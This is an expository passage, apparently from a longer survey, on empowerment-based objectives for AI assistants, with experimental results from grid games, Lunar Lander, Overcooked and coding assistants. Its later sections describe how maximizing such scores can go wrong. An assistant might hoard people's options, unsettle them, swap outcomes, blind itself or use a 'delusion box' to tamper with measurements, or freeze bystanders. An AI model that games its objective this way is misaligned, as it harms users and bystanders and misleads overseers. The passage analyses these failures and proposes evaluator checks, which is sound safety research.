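In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way, and the robot can block the beam without being damaged. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, but only if the person is close enough to walk past. It falls when the robot stands right next to the person, because the robot is then an obstacle. The simulation needed no programmed rules about lasers or keeping a distance from people.

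A robot that maximizes transfer empowerment stays where the person can affect it. One that copies the person's movements whenever it sees them scores well. Salge and Polani note that the score depends only on how consistently the robot responds. A robot that reliably did the opposite of every order would therefore score as well as an obedient one. Salge and Polani expect people to learn a robot's pattern of responses and use it as a set of gestures.

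Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues gave similar drives to a companion character in a dungeon game. When the companion maximized only its own empowerment, it did not follow the player into a narrow corridor, where it would have few moves. It followed once the researchers added a term for its influence on the player. It also avoided standing in front of the player, because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. It was less likely to flee when the researchers added the assumption that the player would not kill it.

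When enemies threatened both characters, the companion saved itself first, leaving the player with a minor injury, and then rescued the player. That breaks Asimov's order of priority, though the player may well prefer a small wound to losing a companion. Salge and Polani have no settled way to combine the three terms. If human empowerment strictly came first, the robot would almost always find some tiny gain in it to pursue and would never get to the other two. A weighted sum avoids this, but someone has to choose the weights. Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone might be enough over a long horizon, since a person with a working, responsive robot has more future options.

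The robot in their simulations looks only a few steps ahead, so the simulations do not test the conjecture. A short horizon also makes the robot oppose restrictions whose benefits come later, such as environmental rules. Salge and Polani therefore offer the three terms as rules of thumb for behaviour, not as a complete ethics for robots.

### Assistance via Empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the term for human empowerment into a reward that an assistant could learn from:

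R = R₀ + c × E.

E is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, c is the weight on E, and R₀ covers the assistant's other goals, such as avoiding collisions. AvE stands for "Assistance via Empowerment".

Du and colleagues first tested their assistant on a grid, where a simulated person heads straight for a goal but cannot move the heavy blocks around them. The assistant can move the blocks and see everything except the goal. It estimates the person's empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. They compared it with assistants that infer the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the results for a person boxed in at the centre of the grid, over 100 trials.

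| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from every cell on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, and the two stayed stuck. An assistant that raises empowerment would move the block regardless of the person's goal, because the block restricts where the person can go. With that assistant, however, the person needed almost twice as many steps as with correct goal inference. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when there are few candidate goals and the true one is among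 them.

The other test used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot program received the player's last 20 commands but not the flags' positions, and could override a command it rated bad enough. Calculating empowerment properly took too long for live play, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random continuations from each position and used the spread of the craft's final positions instead. Like the entropy of future paths, this spread doesn't separate control from noise, and they acknowledge that using it assumes the noise is the same everywhere.

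The first tests paired the copilot with simulated pilots that had various faults. On its own, a pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed in 12% of its attempts. It landed in 9% with an ordinary copilot and 31% with one that also received the empowerment bonus. For a pilot with slow reactions, the bonus made no real difference (37% against 38%).

Then 20 people played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the bonus. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). Their ratings of their own control rose from 3.6 to 4.7, but this difference was not significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggest this may be because the copilot steadied and slowed the craft but took away some of their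 sideways steering. The study is therefore good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it made them feel more in control.

The result also depended on the weight c. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 in simulation, and 0.001 worked best. Higher values made the copilot concentrate more on stability. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing. A hovering craft can still go in many directions and a landed one cannot, so this is a small example of Byrnes's objection that an AI devoted to people's power would never let them use it. The successful copilot also earned a reward for landing, so its success supports adding empowerment to a known task, not making it the whole objective.

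### Counting another agent's choices

Du and colleagues' assistant needed a simulator to try out possible futures. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques wanted a helper that could learn just by watching. They replaced empowerment with three measures of the "choice" open to the leader, their term for the agent being helped.

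- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

All three measures depend on how the leader actually behaves, as effective empowerment does. Without noise, entropic choice equals effective empowerment. The helper also has to subtract its own contribution to the score, because otherwise it could raise the score by moving at random.

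In one grid, the leader's apple lies behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper learned to hold the door open if it looked far enough ahead and gave later choices enough weight. In another grid, the apple lies at the end of a dead-end passage, and the helper only has to keep out of the way. A helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers the leader few choices. A longer horizon removed the problem, but it required a setting that suited this particular grid. Du and colleagues' method was also sensitive to the horizon. It opened the door only with horizons of two to five steps, and kept the passage clear only with horizons of one or two.

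Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice in their larger tests because it takes little computation. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded only for the leader's choice did about as well as one rewarded for the apples. In a game of tag, three such helpers shielded the leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the leader's choice changes at every moment, while the reward arrives only when someone catches the leader.

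They also built a test with no spatial movement. The helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of which used only two of them. Random handouts left consumers without what they wanted 34% of the time. The rate was 8% both for a helper that knew the consumers' preferences and for one that maximized immediate choice.

These results are encouraging for a helper that has no information about goals, but immediate choice is an odd thing to maximize. Like Suppes's measure of freedom, it is low for someone who knows exactly what to do. It works in the foraging game because the leader has only one sensible move when it has to wait for a partner and is undecided when several apples are within reach, but people can be undecided for much worse reasons.

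### A learned estimate of influence

Vivek Myers and colleagues addressed both problems, the simulator and the missing link to consequences, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). Their assistant maximizes effective empowerment and learns to estimate it from experience, by comparing two predictions of the future:

reward = log₂ [P(future | situation, both agents' actions) / P(future | situation, assistant's action)].

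Suppose a dish of soup is ready shortly after the person acts. If knowing the action quadruples the probability of this outcome, the assistant earns log₂ 4, or 2 bits, but it earns nothing if the soup would have been ready whatever the person did. The assistant estimates the logarithm with neural networks, much as Song and colleagues do, without computing either probability directly. The estimate is correct up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

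Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward, so high empowerment guarantees at least some reward. The proof assumes that the person is more likely to choose better actions, that they could eventually reach any state, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. Real goals are not spread evenly, and Thorstad makes the same objection to the power-seeking theorems. The guarantee is also limited because an assistant can raise the minimum reward without raising the actual reward.

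The new method learned more slowly than the older one on Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, but ended up about equally good. With more blocks, up to ten, the new method did much better than the older one, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tested their method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate recorded play took the person's role. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

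| Kitchen | Learned estimate | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The learned estimate performed best in every kitchen, beating the random assistant by 21% to 40%. Beating a random assistant is a weak test, but the other two methods often failed it. In one episode, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Someone concerned only with finishing a dish might have filled the second pot. By adding to the first pot, the assistant increased the effect of the person's choice, which is what the formula rewards.

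Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people. It has to observe the person's actions, which may be hard outside a game. They also identify risks in maximizing empowerment, including conflict with goals that close off other options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how helping one person can disempower bystanders.

### Empower, a method for language models

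Evan Ellis, Myers and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025). Coding assistants often suggest a large block of code, which the programmer accepts and then has to repair where the assistant guessed wrong. Their method, Empower, is meant to prevent this by training an assistant to write only the obvious code and then stop.

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
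2. Ask a language model how probable it finds the text that actually came next, token by token. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total surprise, −log₂ of its probability, stays below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to produce exactly that continuation from that starting point and then stop.

The model in step 2 is an untrained copy of the assistant, and its input is only the code so far, not the problem the code is meant to solve. Suppose it assigns these probabilities to the next five tokens.

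| Token | Its probability | Probability of the continuation so far | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% | 0.03 bits |
| 2 | 95% | 93% | 0.10 bits |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 0.25 bits |
| 4 | 30% | 25% | 1.99 bits |
| 5 | 20% | 5% | 4.31 bits |

The assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer when the threshold is 0.32 bits, and to write four when it is 4 bits. Training doesn't require user ratings or tests of whether the code works.

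Ellis and colleagues justify the rule with the bound on effective empowerment described earlier, under which an action cannot carry more information about the future than its own entropy. By this measure, someone who types predictable code exerts little influence, and so loses little if an assistant types it for them. This part of the argument is sound. They also conclude that the programmer's next decision will be influential, but this does not follow, because the bound only limits how much influence a decision can have. For example, programmers may be equally likely to call a variable "total" or "result", and the program will run the same way whichever they choose.

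### Results with simulated and real programmers

In the simulated tests, a larger language model acted as the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. After each suggestion, the programmer model could accept it, reject it or finish. Unless it finished, it then added up to ten tokens of its own. Ellis and colleagues set the threshold at 0.32 bits and compared Empower with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens, and with untrained assistants, some of which were limited to short suggestions. The table gives the share of problems solved.

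| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | With the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, though one gap is within the margin of error. The abstract of the 2025 version gives an average gain of 192% over a trained alternative, but that is about the largest single gain in the tables. The six gains over the alternative trained to write 20 tokens average about 107%. The abstract of the version accepted for a 2026 machine-learning conference omits the 192% figure.

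These results have two limitations. The same model generated the assistant's training programs and later simulated the programmer, so the assistant was tested on a coding style it had already seen in training. The comparison also has no simulated programmer working alone, so it ranks the assistants but doesn't show whether any of them is better than no assistant.

In the user study, 18 participants each worked on one of two small Python problems, such as tracking a player on a grid with lava squares. They spent 25 minutes on the problem without help, then 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

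| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference amounts to 14 people out of 18, which would happen about 1.5% of the time if people had no preference. The difference in relevance could easily be chance. The acceptance rate was 31% higher in relative terms but rose by less than two percentage points, and both rates are low. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that programmers accept about 30% of the suggestions from a commercial JetBrains tool, though they use it for different work.

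Multiplying these figures gives about 17 accepted and 190 rejected suggestions per participant for Empower, compared with about 21 accepted and 310 rejected for the untrained model. Empower's main benefit seems to have been fewer interruptions. Ellis and colleagues do not report whether people solved the problem more often or faster with either assistant, and a comparison would have been difficult because everyone had already worked on the same problem.

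### Empowerment or knowing when to stop

Empower never estimates what a programmer's choice will lead to, so its success may come entirely from stopping when the next token is uncertain. A calculation of the programmer's effort, which doesn't involve influence or options, supports the same habit. Ellis and colleagues score assistants partly by this effort, and they count writing a token as five times as much effort as reading one. By that measure, adding another token to a suggestion is worthwhile if the suggestion would still have more than a 20% chance of being right, ignoring the effort of deleting mistakes. That corresponds to a threshold of 2.3 bits, which lies between the 0.32 bits used in the simulations and the 4 bits used in the study with real people.

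Other developers have reached similar designs this way, without appealing to empowerment. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) trains a model to leave a placeholder wherever it is uncertain, on the grounds that editing wrong guesses takes effort. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its completion model on how users responded to suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which is similar to the pattern in the Empower study.

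The simulations show that choosing where to stop matters, because Empower beat assistants trained on the same programs to write completions of fixed or random length. None of those assistants stopped according to confidence, but adding one that did would not settle the question, since Empower's own rule is based on confidence. A better experiment would use choices that are all uncertain but differ in how much they influence what follows. An assistant that tracked influence, perhaps with Myers and colleagues' estimator, would fill in an arbitrary variable name and leave the choice of algorithm to the programmer, while one that tracked only confidence would stop at both. If programmers did better with the first assistant, that would support empowerment as a goal.

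People's preferences alone would not show whether an assistant leaves them in charge. They seem to have liked one that did in the coding study, but they can also like one that doesn't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Users gave higher approval ratings to the conversations where this risk was greater.

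No published test appears to have applied Empower to a model released in 2026, and the method could behave differently with stronger models. The rule leaves the programmer to write whatever the predicting model cannot predict, so if that model could predict nearly all of a program, the same threshold would train the assistant to write nearly all of it. Ellis and colleagues partly avoided this by hiding the programming problem from the predicting model. They also suggest extending the method to agents that act for a person whenever that person's next action is predictable. Such agents would take over most from people with settled habits, including decisions those people would rather make themselves.

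## How the measures fail when they are maximized

Most of the assistants in the last section optimized their measure only weakly, either because they gave it a small weight next to another reward or because they looked only a few steps ahead in a game with little to exploit. A more capable AI would search for the state with the highest score, which may be one that nobody wants to be in.

### A board of useless switches

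Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that maximizing a person's empowerment can lead an assistant to leave them unable to reach any of their goals. In a small version of their example, a person stands in a hallway with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one. The hallway also has a board of seven switches, which affect nothing except their own positions. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

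With working switches, the person can flip one of the seven switches at each step or leave the board as it is. These eight distinguishable actions allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories over three steps, so the empowerment is log₂ 512, or 9 bits. With working doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, and then stays there. Including the history in which they never enter a room, there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, so the empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

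| | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Different histories | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Chance of reaching the chosen room | 0% | 100% |

The assistant therefore disables the doors and turns on the board. The gap widens with time, and over ten steps the board gives 30 bits while the doors give 5.36. The theorem holds for any number of goals and any length of interaction, as long as there are more switches than goals.

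A phone with hundreds of colour settings and no way to cancel a subscription is a fairly realistic version of the board. Any detailed description of the world contains far more things that someone could influence than things they want to influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, for example, that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

Effective empowerment does better here, at least at first, because an assistant that maximized it would open the doors. A person who wants to enter a room keeps trying its door. If only the switches work, these attempts change nothing and the score is zero. If the doors work, the score is 2 bits, because the person's actions determine which of four rooms they end up in.

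However, this depends on the person continuing to try. Someone who gives up and flips switches at random can generate the full 9 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that maximizing influence requires random behaviour, which is of little use to someone pursuing a goal. The assistant would therefore score higher with a bored person flipping switches than with someone who has a goal and an open door.

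An evaluator would see empowerment rise while people completed no more of what they set out to do. In the logs, the evaluator might find someone repeatedly trying a control that did nothing, even though the controls around it worked. To catch this, the evaluator has to find out what people were trying to do and measure separately whether they succeeded.

### An interface that delivers the wrong thing

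A natural fix is to count influence only when it depends on the person's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goal revelation as the mutual information between the goal a person is pursuing and what then happens. It is zero when only the switches work, because the person's failed attempts look the same whichever room they want. It is 2 bits when the doors work. Goal revelation can never exceed empowerment.

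Their second theorem shows that goal revelation can be high even when people never get what they want. Suppose a drinks machine has a button for tea and a button for coffee, and a customer is equally likely to want either. The machine delivers the right drink nine times in ten and otherwise breaks down. An onlooker who sees a drink knows what the customer wanted, and one who sees a breakdown learns nothing, so the onlooker learns 0.9 bits on average. If someone swaps the wires so that each button delivers the other drink, an onlooker who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits.

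| Machine | Goal revelation | Customers who get what they want |
|---|---|---|
| Wired correctly | 0.9 bits | 90% |
| Wires swapped | 0.9 bits | 0% |

The same is true of any rearrangement in which every goal leads to the outcome of some other goal. No formula based only on goal revelation can distinguish the two machines, but a score such as individual power, which is based on people's chances of attaining each goal, does.

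The theorem assumes that customers keep pressing the same button, but in practice they would soon learn to press the other one. *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022) provides some evidence of this from real users. Its program had to learn to turn mouse movements into cursor movements with no information about where people wanted the cursor to go. It began with a random rotation, so moving the mouse right might send the cursor up and to the left. It then tried up to 30 rotations with each of 12 people to find the one with the most mutual information between the person's commands and the resulting changes on screen.

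The program usually settled on a rotation that made the mouse either normal or completely inverted. People did much better with these two rotations than with random ones, so an inverted mouse is evidently easy enough to get used to. The score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with how near people kept the cursor to its target.

This makes the theorem matter less in practice for simple controls that respond at once and can be tried again. It is less reassuring for choices such as a career or a medical treatment, where people may not discover for years that they got the wrong thing. Altered controls can also be much harder to learn than an inverted mouse. Reddy and colleagues note that shuffling all the keys on a keyboard leaves the information from keypress to character unchanged. Their score therefore also rewards interfaces that make people's commands more predictable from the situation, assuming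 that people press keys more erratically when an interface confuses them.

An evaluator would see that people who ask for one thing consistently receive another. The evaluator can also test a measure before anyone uses it, by swapping the outcomes in a simulation and checking whether the score changes. If the score doesn't change, an AI that maximizes the measure has no reason to give people the outcome they asked for instead of the swapped one.

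Reddy and colleagues found another reversal when they applied their score to recordings of people using existing interfaces. Higher scores went with better performance in four of five tasks, but in one set of *Lunar Lander* games, the one-step score had a strong negative correlation with success. The copilot in those games prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it later. The correlation became positive once the researchers measured influence over the end of the game, up to 1,000 steps ahead. Maximizing the one-step score would have favored letting players crash. An evaluator can check for this problem by computing the score at several time horizons and seeing whether the ranking of assistants changes.

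### How often the scores agree

The board and the swapped wires are deliberately extreme examples, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, any of which could be their goal. The person always chose the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted. The researchers then ranked the states by empowerment, by goal revelation and by an attainment score, which here orders states by the person's average chance of reaching a goal.

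| Scores compared | Average rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and attainment | 0.62 | 41.8% |

The rank correlation between empowerment and attainment was 0.58. These results are better than they may look, since two unrelated scores would pick the same best state out of 50 only 2% of the time. The state with the best attainment was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, so the loss was usually small even when the scores disagreed.

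But these environments make the two measures more likely to agree, because every outcome is something the person might want, and there are no useless switches or swapped wires. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. An AI in the real world faces far more outcomes and actions than that.

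A measure that fails when maximized can still look good to an evaluator in every routine check, because it would rise and fall with people's success across ordinary situations. I would therefore give more weight to a close look at the few highest-scoring situations the AI can bring about than to any average correlation with success.

### Hoarding options

Besides useless options, maximizing empowerment has the problem Byrnes raised, that people have to use up some of their power to get what they want. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The family will have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason. Myers and colleagues describe this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment.

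A smaller case can be worked out exactly. Suppose someone has four vouchers that never expire. Each buys one of eight treats, and the person can use at most one voucher a year. The table shows how many different sequences of treats and waiting years are open to them, and the logarithm of that number in bits.

| Years ahead | Four vouchers left | Three vouchers left | Cost of having used one |
|---|---|---|---|
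| 1 | 3.2 bits | 3.2 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 12.7 bits | 11.3 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 10 | 19.8 bits | 16.0 bits | 3.8 bits |

An adviser who looks one year ahead doesn't mind if the person uses a voucher, because the three that remain are more than enough for a year. An adviser who looks ten years ahead would always rather the person kept the voucher. This second adviser gives the same advice every year, always looking ten years ahead, so the person never has a treat. Using a voucher lowers the score, even though vouchers add to it only because the person could use them.

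Because people don't live forever, the horizon could end when the person's life does, but this helps only a little. Using a voucher would still lower the score until the person had four years left. Even then, the adviser would have no reason to recommend using one, because the treat itself adds nothing to the score.

Another reply is that hoarding comes from planning over too short a horizon. The copilot that hovered in *Lunar Lander* looked only a few moments ahead. A real pilot has limited fuel and hopes to live for many years after landing, so over a long horizon a safe landing gives the pilot more influence than hovering. This is a fair point about the lander, but a longer horizon makes hoarding worse with the vouchers, so no single horizon suits both cases.

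The example of the child shows the same difficulty. A baby rules out many trips in its first year, but over thirty years the child may open up more possibilities than those trips would have. The evaluator can count having a child as a gain or a loss by choosing the time horizon, and neither result depends on whether the couple want a child.

A defender can also turn to effective empowerment, the version Myers and colleagues use, which gives no credit for holidays the family would never take. Their result guarantees some reward when the score is high, but it doesn't imply that a low score is bad for people. Contented people with settled habits score low, so an assistant that maximized the score would have a reason to unsettle them.

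Hoarding can also affect the assistant's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham argue that an assistant that simply maximized empowerment would have no reason to make binding promises, even though people can plan better when they know what it will do.

An evaluator would see an assistant that helps with everything except the last step. It might draft a letter but delay sending it, or keep suggesting one more flat to compare before the person signs a lease. Some delay is sensible before an irreversible decision, so a single case is weak evidence. A better sign is that people finish irreversible tasks much less often than reversible ones, especially when they have already said they are sure.

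### Changing the person or the measurement

In the examples so far, the AI raises the score by changing the person's surroundings. It could also do so by changing the person or how it takes the measurement, which is often easier than improving anyone's life.

Surprise is especially easy to lower. Under the definition of wellbeing in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, an AI can improve someone's score by changing either what they observe or what they expect. If someone expects a friend to visit in nine weeks out of ten, but the friend comes only every other week, the AI could get the friend to visit more often or lead the person to expect fewer visits.

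| What changes | Average surprise per week |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.74 bits |
| The person learns to expect a visit every other week | 1 bit |
| The friend starts to visit in nine weeks out of ten | 0.47 bits |
| The friend stops visiting, and the person learns to expect almost no visits (one week in a thousand) | 0.001 bits |

The person who has lost a friend and now expects to be without them gets the best score. This is the dark-room problem again, except that the AI imposes the predictable situation on someone else. Adding a preference for company to the person's model would make the last row score badly, but only if the AI can't weaken that preference too.

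Da Costa and colleagues also allow the AI's own target to depend on the data it has seen, so that it can learn how much harm to treat as normal. This could be useful, but an AI that had mostly observed people in distress might come to accept distress as the target.

An AI maximizing predictive information could make someone's life more regular. If a person picks one of eight activities at random each evening, the predictive information from one evening to the next is zero. If the AI made them follow a fixed rota of the same eight activities, it would rise to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. They would do each activity as often as before, but no longer when they felt like it. Hanging a clock with three hands in front of them would add 15.4 bits if the evaluator counted everything they saw.

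An AI that maximizes effective empowerment could gain by making people more erratic, as with the bored person at the switches. Rewarding predictable behavior creates the opposite incentive. Reddy and colleagues describe an interface so frustrating that the user gives the same command whatever happens. The commands are then perfectly predictable, but only because the user has given up. To avoid this, their score also rewards variety in the user's commands over time.

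An AI may be able to raise the score without affecting the person at all. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant could exploit the score by restricting its own observations. Suppose a person will cook either soup or rice, with equal probability, and has written the choice on a shopping list. An assistant that reads the list can already predict the meal, so it learns nothing new about it from the person's actions in the kitchen and records zero bits of influence. If the assistant avoids looking at the list, it records 1 bit, even though the person eats the same dinner.

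A more drastic version gives the AI direct control over what it observes. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call a device that does this a "delusion box" and analyse four kinds of agents that might use one, including agents that seek reward and agents that seek accurate predictions. According to a summary titled *delusion box*, they argue that many simple agents would use it. For example, an agent whose reward depends only on its inputs would replace them with whatever input signals the highest reward. Similarly, an assistant that measured a person's surprise through a camera could show itself a recording in which nothing unexpected happened.

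These changes would leave different traces. If the AI had lowered someone's expectations, the evaluator would see fewer complaints while the person's circumstances stayed the same or got worse. If it had made their life regular, their days would look more and more alike. In both cases, the person might sincerely report being content, so the evaluator needs a record of what they wanted before the AI arrived. If the AI had tampered with the measurement, its score would improve while readings from an independent instrument did not.

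Such checks also lose their value once the AI's training depends on them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore recommend using the satisfaction floor, a statistic they derive from records of how people use a system, only for monitoring. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that even their measure, which depends on whether people can attain their goals, could lead an AI to mislead people about how others will behave.

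### Harm to bystanders

An assistant can also harm other people while giving its own user exactly the benefit the measure is meant to capture. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* describes a scheduling assistant that keeps its manager's calendar flexible by reserving scarce meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. This can happen without any intent to harm them, and even if the assistant has no information that they exist.

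To study such effects, the paper introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5-by-5 grids. Each contains a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal, and when one of them reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. The researchers trained some assistants to raise the user's effective empowerment, measured three steps ahead, and others to help the user reach their current goal. The paper calls the second approach goal inference, although these assistants could observe the goal. Neither kind of training took the bystander into account.

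The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
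| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates range from 27% to 96%. The paper's definition counts any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant that was equally likely to help or hinder the bystander would have a rate of about 50%. Several of the figures are close to that. The rates therefore show that these assistants often harm bystanders, but not that they generally do them more harm than good. The 96% rate, however, can hardly be accidental.

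The way the assistants caused harm depended on what they could do.

- Assistants that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them towards the bystander's goal. They then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode, while the bystander kept trying to reach it.
- Assistants that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow passage and stood in it until the user came that way. This happened in some training runs and not in others.
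- In one layout where the assistant could move any box, the bystander started out trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant left the bystander where it was.
- Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly when it tried to move near the user.

Goal inference did much worse than empowerment when the assistant could freeze the bystander. The paper suggests that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removes. The assistant trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. If this explanation is right, empowerment's low rate of 27% is partly due to a crude assumption about bystanders. An assistant with a more accurate model of them might find that freezing some of them helps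 its user.

Knowing exactly what one person wants does not make an assistant safer for everyone else, and here it made the assistant much more dangerous. The difference between the two approaches was also clear when the assistant could move any box, but too small to be reliable when the assistant could move only boxes next to it. Greater ability did not always mean more harm. Under empowerment, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant no longer had to stand next to a box to move it, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

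An evaluator who measured only the user would miss harm to the bystander, because the user's empowerment and success could both be rising. The evaluator has to measure the bystander too, and compare the result with what would have happened under another assistant. Blocking and freezing are fairly easy to spot, because the bystander keeps trying to move and failing. Neglect is harder to spot, because the records contain only a person in a corner and an assistant busy elsewhere. The evaluator can detect it only by comparing the assistant with one that would have moved the box.

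One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. The researchers tried this in a separate set of 110 layouts, in which the user and the bystander had to collect a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106 layouts, an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user did so significantly less often.

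Whether that is a good trade depends on how much each person's interests should count, which the formula doesn't determine. The researchers gave the two people equal weight and acknowledge that there is no obviously correct choice of weights. Equal weights can still be harsh. A person who goes from two options to one loses 1 bit, and a person who goes from 100 to 400 gains 2 bits, so the assistant would leave one person with no choice to give the other 300 more options, and an evaluator who tracked only the sum would record an improvement of 1 bit.

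Joint empowerment also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do. That is feasible in a grid with one bystander, but much less so in an office or on a street. Even with a complete list of the people affected, someone would still have to decide whose empowerment the assistant should raise. Myers and colleagues warn that reversing the sign in their method would produce an assistant that minimizes a person's empowerment, which someone could use against political opponents.

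## Replacing or limiting the measure

Empowerment fails in several ways because its formula counts influence even when no one can use it to get what they want. Heitzig and Potham replace empowerment with a score based on people's chances of reaching goals. Other proposals change how scores add up across lives, or keep a measure but stop the AI from maximizing it.

### From influence to attainable goals

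Heitzig and Potham represent a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they want. A person's goal-attainment capability, C, is their chance of reaching such a state if they pursued it, discounted for delay:

C(s, g) = 1 if goal g holds in state s; otherwise γ × E[C(s′, g)].

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the process ends before the person reaches the goal, C is zero. If γ is 0.9 and a person would reach a goal in three steps half the time and never reach it otherwise, their capability for that goal is 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36.

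To calculate this, the AI needs a model of how the person would behave if they had each goal, including their habits, mistakes and false beliefs.

Individual power combines the capabilities over all the goals on a list:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)ᶻ.

The number z (greater than 1) sets how strongly the score favours reliable goals over uncertain ones. Someone who can reach any of k goals with certainty scores log₂ k bits. The table applies the formula to the lamp switch from the first section, with z = 2, no discount, and "lamp on" and "lamp off" as the goals.

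| Switch | Chance of reaching each goal | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
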